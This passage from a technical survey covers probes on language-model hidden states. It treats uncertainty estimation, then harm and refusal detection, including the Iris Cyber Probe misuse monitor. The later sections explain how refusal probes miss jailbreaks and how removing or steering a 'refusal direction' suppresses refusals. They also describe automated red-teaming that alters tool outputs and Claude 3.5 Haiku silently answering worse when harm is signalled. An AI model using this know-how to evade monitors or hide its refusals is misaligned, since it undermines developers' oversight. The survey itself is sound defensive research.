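| MMLU | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summaries | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The table shows results for the best layer in the last third of each model. On MMLU, the probe was as well calibrated as the baseline and more useful. The gain was largest where a wrong answer has serious consequences. For the riskiest third of tasks, the area was 0.80 with the probe and 0.74 with the baseline.

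On tool calls, the probe had a worse smooth ECE than the recalibrated token probabilities but was much more useful. The token probabilities scored almost the same as always predicting the base rate (0.777), while the probe closed about 42% of the gap between that baseline and an estimator that is always right. Recalibrating the random forests as well generally lowered their smooth ECE without reducing the area under EURO.

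Choosing the best layer by its results could inflate the probe's score, but it can't explain the gain, because versions that combined information from all the layers reached 0.87 and 0.88 on tool calls.

Subramani and colleagues compared hidden states only with token probabilities, which weakens the comparison. The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an output gets longer, even if each token has a fairly high probability, so it is a crude measure for a tool call with many parameters. The comparison left out verbalised confidence, P(True) and classifiers that use the text. When Li, Ma and Wang added hidden states to a richer predictor, the gains were only modest. The tool-call result shows that hidden states contain useful information that the output's total probability lacks, but a better baseline might recover some of it.

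A summary counted as correct if enough of its wording overlapped with a reference summary. About 22% of summaries counted as correct at the chosen cut-off, about 60% at a slightly lower one, and about 6% at a slightly higher one. No method did much better than the others at any of these cut-offs. A probe depends on its labels, so it can hardly learn to predict correctness if small changes in wording decide whether a good summary counts as correct.

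### Choosing the probe

More complicated classifiers have done little better than linear probes. Yang and colleagues found that probes with an extra layer performed about the same as linear ones, and Kale found that linear probes did best. Subramani and colleagues preferred random forests because they did slightly better than logistic regression in early experiments. In the forecasting and judge experiments, the choice of pooling rule or loss affected calibration more than the extra layer did for Yang and colleagues.

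Some methods use how a hidden state changes across layers instead of its value at one layer. One ACUTE estimator uses the cosine similarity between the hidden state at each earlier layer and the one at the last layer, so it needs only 35 numbers for a model with 36 layers. It kept much of the benefit, with an area under EURO of 0.83 on tool calls, compared with 0.87 for the late-layer probe.

Other path methods use a fixed formula and need no labels. Chain-of-Embedding, for instance, measures how far the hidden state moves and turns between layers. In the JudgeBench comparison by Radharapu and colleagues, one version had an AUROC of 0.691 for GPT-OSS 20B, better than the probe's 0.620. For Qwen 32B, the same version scored 0.463, slightly worse than guessing, while the probe scored 0.712. A developer would need labelled examples to find out whether such a formula works on a particular model,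 and could then use those examples to train a probe.

Bayesian linear probes address a different problem. An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights, even if many other sets fit the training data almost equally well. A Bayesian probe keeps a probability distribution over the weights, so each hidden state h gets a range of possible logits with a mean m and a variance v. If the weights have a normal distribution with covariance matrix S, then v = hᵀSh. A common approximation for the resulting probability is

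p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

If m is 2, the probability is 0.88 when v is 0 and 0.78 when v is 4. The variance is large when h points in a direction that the training examples barely covered, so the probe becomes less confident on unfamiliar hidden states. This may reduce overconfidence from having few labels. The variance term doesn't help when a new hidden state looks familiar but its relationship to correctness has changed, because it measures only how well the training data determine the weights.

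## Where uncertainty probes fail

An uncertainty probe is trained on one set of questions, answered by one model and graded in one way. If any of these changes, its scores may be wrong. A probe can also perform well for a reason that has little to do with the model's knowledge, such as detecting hard questions.

### When the questions change

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), linear probes trained to detect errors on one dataset rarely beat a score based only on the model's output logits when tested on another. The study covered four models and ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. It tested a suggestion from some early studies that one probe could detect errors on any subject, because language models seemed to represent truth in the same way everywhere. Most of the probes' AUROCs on other datasets were above 0.5, but none could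 fall below 0.5 because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.6 to catch signals that reverse between datasets. Transfer worked best between datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, ran a much larger test with more than 2,000 probes. They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as a system rejects the least trusted ones first. A PRR of 1 matches a perfect order, 0 matches a random one, and a negative PRR is worse than random. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using a small neural network probe on a middle layer:

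| Training data | Probe, short answers | Token probabilities, short answers | Probe, long answers | Token probabilities, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
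| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe, one of the most robust in the study, beat token probabilities only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe on the top layer did nearly as well under that condition (PRR 0.54), but its PRR fell to −0.12 when it was trained on one other dataset for the same task. A developer who tests only on questions from the training dataset would see little difference between the two layers.

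The information hadn't disappeared from the hidden states, because new probes trained on the new datasets could still find it. The relationship between hidden states and correctness had changed. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, examined this change by comparing the weights of linear probes trained on seven datasets. For two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, they computed

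cosine similarity = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity between two probes' weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal. For Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs were below 0.5, while the pair for two similar sets of factual questions was above 0.7. Calling the other pairs nearly orthogonal overstates the result, because two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A similarity of 0.4 therefore means that the probes have quite a lot in common.

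In another, more convincing test, they trained a probe on labelled examples from one task but allowed it to use only combinations of the weights of the probes for the other six tasks. It still did worse than an ordinary probe for that task. However, a single probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than a separate probe for each, so one probe can cover several tasks if its training data include all of them.

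Moving to a new dataset usually changes the subject, the style and the way wrong answers were written all at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates these changes. The researchers took 500 medical exam questions and had Claude rewrite each one, with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. Linear probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in that style. Here is how much it fell after each change:

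| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes were only slightly better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the original exam's format made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). The researchers suspect that the cause is the way MedMCQA's wrong options were written, but they reached this explanation by elimination and didn't test it.

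Ranking got worse in all these experiments, but calibration can fail even when ranking holds up. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a whole language model, rather than a probe, to predict whether other models' answers to MMLU questions were correct. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.896, almost the same as that of a model trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained model. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031.

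The medical probes were badly calibrated even before the exam changed. Their average ECE across the four styles was 0.341, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.135. With about 100 test cases split into ten bins, chance could produce an ECE of around 0.1, so Platt scaling may have removed most of the real error. Platt scaling wouldn't help on MedMCQA, where the probes had lost most of their ability to rank answers.

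Recalibration can also carry over to new questions. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one set of questions lowered ECE on others by an average of 13.9 percentage points, while AUROC rose by only 0.2 points. The correction transferred better between similar sets than to or from PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

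More flexible probes sometimes transfer better. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) compares small neural networks with linear probes, all trained on TriviaQA. For Gemma 2 2B, the neural network's AUROC fell from 0.81 on TriviaQA to 0.65 on PopQA, where logistic regression was no better than chance. The neural network was best in five of six transfer tests, but all three linear probes beat it on PopQA for a small Qwen model. The probe in *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer. Its average AUROC fell by 8.6% on new datasets, compared with 10.2% and 11.7% for two ordinary hidden-state probes.

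Stacey and colleagues built a system that relies less on the probe and more on token probabilities as questions become less familiar. It measures familiarity by how far a hidden state is from the training examples, relative to how spread out they are. For short answers from Llama, this raised the PRR to 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on many other datasets. When the test data differed more from the training data, the PRR was 0.57, the same as for token probabilities alone. For long answers, where token probabilities are useless, the system's PRR was 0.20 even on familiar data, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone.

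### Errors that resemble facts

A probe may detect that a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, whether or not the model's answer is correct. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text, so a model may answer that Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states during this kind of error are much like those during a correct answer.

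They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked later tokens from using information about the subject, here Obama, and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. A large change meant that the answer depended heavily on the subject. The researchers sorted the answers into three groups:

- Factual associations were correct answers (3,506).
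- Associated hallucinations were wrong answers that depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did (1,406).
- Unassociated hallucinations were the other wrong answers (7,381).

For each kind of error, they trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits:

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
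|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token, Llama | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the last token, Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability, Llama | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject, Llama | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Associated errors were much harder to detect, and they were most common for popular subjects. Among the most popular subjects (by Wikipedia page views), 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least popular, only 1% of answers were associated errors.

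A test with many obscure subjects can therefore overstate a probe's performance on popular ones. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones, its overall AUROC would be 0.93 on the least popular subjects and 0.86 on the most popular. The real figures may be lower, because adding associated errors to the training data reduced the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to 0.8.

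Fine-tuning Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong had the same problem. When trained and tested on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions, compared with only 33% when trained and tested on associated errors.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers defined the groups. They classed errors as associated if they depended on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so some similarity was inevitable. They also altered the hidden states of the subject and of the last token directly. Altering either one affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, which suggests that the similarity extends beyond the test used to define the groups. The experiment covers only short factual completions and leaves out verbalised confidence.

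An AUROC of 0.69 also means that the hidden states hold some information about associated errors, while the answer's probability holds none. Orgad and colleagues found something similar when they sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong. But a probe can choose the right answer only if the model sometimes gives it. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognise questions on which a model kept repeating the same wrong answer. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that drew many different answers.

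### Hard questions or self-knowledge?

Researchers often take a successful probe as evidence that a model knows what it knows. The argument goes like this:

1. A probe on a model's hidden states predicts which new questions the model will answer correctly.
2. An observer without access to those hidden states couldn't predict this equally well.
3. So the hidden states contain information about the model's own knowledge.

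Studies often don't test the second step. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that can answer few history questions but can answer those about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned to predict failure on history questions would be right most of the time, but it would wrongly predict that the model can't answer a question about Lincoln.

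Dates can have the same effect. If a test mixes easy questions about events before a model's training cutoff with questions about later events, a probe can predict correctness just by detecting a recent year in the question. Kazei therefore included obscure earlier facts, which the model often gets wrong, and tested the probe on earlier events alone. Kazei also counts hidden states as evidence of self-knowledge only if the probe beats a classifier that uses features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords.

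A stricter test is whether a different model can predict the errors equally well. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. Both models may have learned almost nothing about which questions Llama gets wrong, so their similar accuracy is only weak evidence that Llama lacks self-knowledge.

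Their other results show more clearly that a model has little advantage in predicting whether its own answers are correct. When the predictors were also given the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. It predicted the correctness of Qwen3-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers (0.876 against 0.853). The general predictor was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each specialised one, which may explain much of its lead.

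In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with probes. They gave each question to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the last token of the question. For example, one probe might predict Llama's correctness from Llama's hidden states and another from Gemma's. On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage.

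This could happen even if models have self-knowledge, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that Gemma will succeed also helps predict whether Llama will. To remove the effect of this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

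On these questions, a model's own hidden states worked better than other models' in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with it coming from fact recall. A model's own hidden states had no advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school problems the other models' hidden states were usually better.

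The factual advantage was small. When the researchers added a larger Qwen model to the comparison, the average lead over all layers on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. Gemma had the largest lead, but the reported figures imply that its own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.53. Testing on disagreements also exaggerates the lead, because a signal that Gemma will succeed then gives the wrong prediction for Llama. That signal would still have to be specific to one model, so the result supports a small amount of self-knowledge about facts.

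Results within a single model are mixed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, among responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens, hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for weighted word counts. But they didn't beat every stronger text classifier. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports that when a reasoning model is prompted to ask a question, the change in its hidden state partly predicts correctness and is only weakly correlated with difficulty.

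A probe that only detects question difficulty is still useful for deciding which answers to check. It is much less useful for choosing which of two models should answer a question, because hard questions tend to be hard for both models.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

A developer would need to grade 25,000 answers to collect 500 mistakes from a model that is right 98% of the time. Harder questions produce more mistakes, but they are expensive to write. The few hundred questions in GPQA cost about $120,000.

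Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, tried making a model worse at easy questions instead. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect questions that the model nearly always gets right. They used 1,000 science and common-sense questions.
2. Make an altered copy of the model. One way is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of its attention layers. The other is unlearning, which adjusts the weights to make the correct answers to chosen questions less likely.
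3. Have the altered model answer the easy questions, then save its hidden states and grade its answers.
4. Train a linear probe on these hidden states and grades.
5. Discard the altered model and use the probe on the original.

The probe is trained on the altered model's hidden states, not the original's. If a question produces hidden state h′ in the altered model and h in the original, switching to the original changes the probe's logit by w·(h − h′), where w is the probe's weight vector. An increase of 1 would raise a probability of 0.71 to 0.87. The kinds of errors may also differ, since a model that has lost a fact may not have the same hidden states as one that never learned it. The alteration therefore has to be large enough to cause errors but small enough to keep the hidden states similar.

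Without hard questions, the researchers couldn't measure which amount of dropout or unlearning worked best. They chose the amount that made the probe's scores on easy questions vary most, because a probe that gives every answer nearly the same high score has learned little about uncertainty.

They tested the probes on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for probes applied after the answer:

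| Test and model | Accuracy | Ordinary probe | Unlearning | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 0.494 | 0.320 | 0.227 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.396 | 0.323 | 0.292 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 12B | 32.3% | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.531 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.423 | 0.281 | 0.219 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.387 | 0.269 | 0.301 |

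Both methods beat the ordinary probe in every row. But always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than all three probes in three of the six rows.

The improvement was mainly in calibration. Across probes applied before and after the answer, dropout lowered AUROC in six of twelve comparisons and raised it in the other six. Much of the gain may therefore come from the probe giving lower scores in general, which helps when the model is often wrong. On easy school science questions, dropout made ECE worse in five of six comparisons. For Phi-4 after the answer, ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.181. Unlearning usually did less damage on these questions, so Hager and colleagues suggest unlearning for models that are seldom asked hard ones.

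### When the grader is wrong

As mistakes become rarer, errors by an automatic grader matter more. Suppose a model gives 900 correct and 100 wrong answers. The grader marks 5% of the correct answers as wrong and 10% of the wrong answers as correct:

| | Marked correct | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actually correct | 855 | 45 |
| Actually wrong | 10 | 90 |

Of the 135 answers marked wrong, 45 are correct, so a third of the errors in the probe's training data are mislabeled. A perfect probe, which gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, would have an AUROC of only 0.83 when measured against these labels. If the model improved to 99% accuracy and the grader stayed the same, about 85% of the answers marked wrong would be correct.

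Calibration suffers too. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the grader marks it correct with probability

q = 0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

A probe trained on many of these labels learns to predict q. It would give 0.95 to an answer that is certainly right and 0.10 to one that is certainly wrong. Its ECE would still be close to zero if the same grader labeled the test set.

Stacey and colleagues compared two automatic graders, a language model judge and AlignScore, which measures whether an answer is factually consistent with a reference. For short answers from Llama, the choice of grader for the training labels hardly mattered on data similar to the training data. When AlignScore graded the test, the PRR was 0.69 for probes trained on AlignScore and 0.66 for probes trained on the judge's labels. For long answers, the figures were 0.39 and −0.08, so the probes trained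 on the judge's labels were useless for predicting AlignScore's grades.

The grader can also change how well a probe seems to transfer. When the short-answer probe for Llama was trained on one dataset from a different task, it kept 51% of its original PRR with AlignScore as the grader and 66% with the judge. Stacey and colleagues still found a large loss with both graders.

If the grader's mistakes are random, a developer can correct the probe's scores by checking a sample of answers by hand to estimate the grader's two error rates, then solving for p. In the example, p = (q − 0.10) / 0.85. This doesn't work if the grader makes systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers, because the probe can learn the same bias.

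## What a harm probe is trained to detect

"Harmful" can describe what the user asked for, what the model wrote, or how serious the situation is, so two careful graders can label the same conversation differently and both be right. Some researchers also train probes to predict whether a model refuses a request, then treat a predicted refusal as a sign of harm.

### Hard cases

Here is how the four targets apply to six imaginary exchanges:

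| Exchange | Harmful request? | Harmful response? | High stakes? | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for ransomware and the model refuses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user asks for ransomware "for a novel" and gets working code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A user asks how to kill a frozen program and the model refuses | No | No | No | Yes |
| A parent asks about a child who swallowed pills and gets good advice | No | No | Yes | No |
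| An administrator has the model scan the company's own network for weak points | No | No | Perhaps | No |
| A thief has the model run the same scan on someone else's network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer who wants to find people seeking ransomware needs labels for requests, since someone who keeps asking may be worth investigating even if the model always refuses. A developer who wants to stop dangerous output needs labels for responses. High-stakes labels also cover the parent's question, which involves no wrongdoing. They can help choose which conversations to check more closely, but they are a bad reason to block a conversation.

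Refusal labels describe a particular model's behavior. If the developer retrains the model to refuse less often, many of these labels change even though the requests stay the same.

The two network scans may use identical commands, so the right label depends on the purpose and on who owns the network. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate labelling rule for each technique. Requests for purely defensive work, such as writing a patch, are always labelled harmless, and requests for purely offensive work, such as spreading a worm or stealing passwords, are always labelled harmful. Requests for penetration testing or network scanning are labelled harmful only when the purpose is malicious.

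A monitoring system can also record several targets at once. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Anthropic's Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The check is a written assessment rather than a probe, with separate fields for whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. At a false-positive rate of 1% on Claude Fable 5, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

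### Harmfulness and refusal

Researchers often compute a "refusal direction" from prompts labelled harmful or harmless. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) averages the last-token hidden states of 450 harmful prompts and of 450 harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. Chat models refuse most blatantly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so this direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

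Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by adding harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the full prompt. The chat format adds a few marker tokens between these two positions, and removing them can make a model stop refusing.

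At each position, the researchers located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the other requests were closer to:

| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | Refused harmful cluster | Accepted harmless cluster |
| Harmless, but refused | Accepted harmless cluster | Refused harmful cluster |

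Hidden states at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the average hidden states of refused and accepted requests at the end of the prompt. For Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions, so they are almost perpendicular.

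Adding either direction to the model's hidden states, which is called steering, made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. That test can't distinguish the directions, because a model might refuse either because it now treats the request as harmful or because steering makes words of refusal more likely. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which these two effects lead to different answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their examples came out like this:

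| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to the cake request should have made the model answer "Certainly". Instead, the model answered "No", even for the bomb request, which suggests that the direction mainly promotes words of refusal. The harmfulness direction must do more than promote the word "Certainly", because adding it makes the model refuse when the request comes without the added question.

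*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) also provides evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals. In the multilingual model it studied, harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing into the late layers. The cosine similarity between the harmful-harmless difference and the refusal change never exceeded 0.10.

Separate directions can still be causally linked. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested OLMo-3 with 42 matched pairs of requests and found that refusal depended on a narrow harm signal rather than on the model's broader moral representations. Removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusal rate from 25% to zero but left its moral judgments almost unchanged. In a less thorough check on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal drew on broad moral content instead.

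### Why a refusal probe misses jailbreaks

Imagine a hidden state with two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal. At the end of the prompt, refused harmful requests average (0.3, 1) and accepted harmless ones average (0, 0). A probe that uses the difference between these averages as its weights gives the following scores:

| Request | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (0.3, 1) | 1.09 |
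| Harmless, accepted | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful, accepted after a jailbreak | (0.3, 0) | 0.09 |
| Harmless, refused | (0, 1) | 1 |

With a threshold halfway between the averages, at 0.545, the probe misses the jailbreak and flags the harmless request that the model refused. Its AUROC is still 1 on a test set containing only refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. A refusal probe can therefore score perfectly on a standard test and still fail on requests that the model should have refused but didn't, which are the ones for which a monitor is most useful.

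Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in real jailbreaks, where the refusal signal was generally weak but the harm signal was still strong for some prompts. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies a request by whether its hidden state is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It detected 75% of the jailbreaks that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. All of these prompts were harmful, so the figures don't measure false alarms. The harm signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, whereas a refusal probe should stop flagging requests that the model no longer refuses.

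A refusal direction may not identify every refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes a direction whose removal reduced a model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But the hidden states of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those of requests it answered, not with those of the harmful requests it refused. This conflicts with the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the prompt, so the pattern may depend on the model, the layer or the kind of request.

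A model can also refuse without saying so. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two answer choices each, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Internal features associated with detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct choice, and suppressing that refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. Researchers who label refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" will miss this behavior.

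### Is harm one direction or many?

A developer might train one probe for all kinds of harm or a separate probe for each. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B for subcategories of harm such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. To see how similar the probes were, they counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the probes' weights. A single direction was enough in all but one layer.

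If the 55 weight vectors have equal length and every pair has cosine similarity c, the share accounted for by the main direction is

(1 + 54c) / 55

This reaches 95% when c is about 0.95, so the probes were nearly identical. But each was trained on only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless examples were ten prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Any difference in style between the two collections could appear in all 55 probes. Accuracy averaged 0.90 on similar test data but only 0.65 on other datasets.

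Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were also highly accurate, so the information that separates these prompts is not confined to one direction, even though the first 55 probes all found nearly the same one.

Maruyama and Pace used up to 1,000 training prompts for each of seven kinds of harm and tracked the direction for each kind through the training of OLMo 3 7B. The directions were related but never merged. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together, while the one for privacy violations was the clear outlier. Some of this structure was present before training began, so it must partly reflect the wording of the prompts. A general harm probe could do well on average and still be weak on privacy, so developers should report results for each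 category.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares directions from eleven categories of refusal. According to the summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), steering along any of them produced refusals about equally well, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example, whether it cited its own limitations.

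### Conversation, turn or chunk

Training a harm probe also requires choosing how much text each label covers. Suppose a user asks for ransomware, the model refuses, and the user then gets help with a spreadsheet. A single label for the whole conversation marks all of it as harmful. Labelling each exchange separately still marks the refusal as harmful along with the request. Labelling smaller chunks, each with one request, action or explanation, marks only the ransomware request as harmful.

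With one label per conversation, a probe that carries information from token to token can learn to raise its score at the ransomware request and never lower it. Training doesn't penalise this, because the conversation contains harm. The resulting probe is useful for finding conversations to review but poor at deciding when to block a response and when to let the model continue.

Alfano and colleagues tested this by training two otherwise identical probes, one on chunk labels and one on conversation labels. They measured performance at false-positive rates up to 10%, using a version of AUROC that is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect detection. If this version has the value p, then

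average recall = 0.05 + 0.95 × (2p − 1)

where the average covers all false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. These are the results for the middle of three learning rates:

| What the probe had to rank | Trained on chunks | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User requests | 0.896 | 0.654 |
| The model's own text and actions | 0.860 | 0.624 |
| Whole conversations | 0.943 | 0.960 |

For requests, the formula gives an average recall of 80% with chunk labels and 34% with conversation labels. For detecting whether harm occurred anywhere in a conversation, conversation labels were slightly better, with 92% recall compared with 89% for chunk labels. The other two learning rates gave the same pattern. Chunk labels require more labelling, since the training conversations had about 20 labelled chunks each.

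### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues developed these labels for the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI introduced in November 2026 to detect cyber misuse of its language model Beam. Beam can work as an agent, carrying out tasks by running commands and using other tools, so its conversations can be long. Their median length in the test data is about 19,000 tokens.

Just over half of the training conversations came from deployment, about a third from an automated red-teaming system, and the rest from two outside vendors. In the red-teaming system, a language model plays the attacker. It starts with a goal and, based on the target model's responses, can send another message, return to an earlier point or alter a tool's output. The tools either run in an isolated container or another language model simulates their output.

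A harmful goal may still lead to a refusal, so the goal can't serve as the label. The labelling pipeline instead works as follows:

1. A language model takes the whole conversation and divides it into chunks. A chunk can include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so an alert during the reasoning counts as correct.
2. A language model judge answers a fixed series of questions about the cyber policy, using the conversation so far.
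3. When an answer is uncertain, the judge moves to more specific questions or follows both branches.
4. The chunk gets a label only if every possible outcome agrees. An unlabelled chunk still provides context, but the probe isn't trained to predict its label.

This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 training conversations. Another 6,390 conversations were for validation and 6,282 for testing, and related conversations stayed in the same split.

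The probe takes the 5,120 numbers that enter one layer of Beam at each token and reduces them to 64. A small recurrent network then updates a memory of 128 numbers. For each number in the memory,

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate

The network calculates a candidate value and a number z, between 0 and 1, from the current token. If the old value is 0.8 and the candidate is 0.1, a z of 0.05 gives 0.765, which keeps most of the old value, while a z of 0.9 gives 0.17, which mostly replaces it. The probe can therefore keep evidence from an earlier request and drop it after a refusal. A final linear layer turns the memory into a harm score. The probe has 349,697 weights, about 94% of them in the first step.

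The researchers set thresholds on validation data so that at most 5% of harmless conversations would be flagged, with separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's own text and actions. They compared the probe with three language model classifiers, which gave each chunk a score from 0 to 100. The results on the test set were:

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
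|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.83% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.21% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.11% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.47% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

In 56% of the harmful conversations, the probe's first alert came during the first harmful chunk. It came earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and the probe missed the other 6%.

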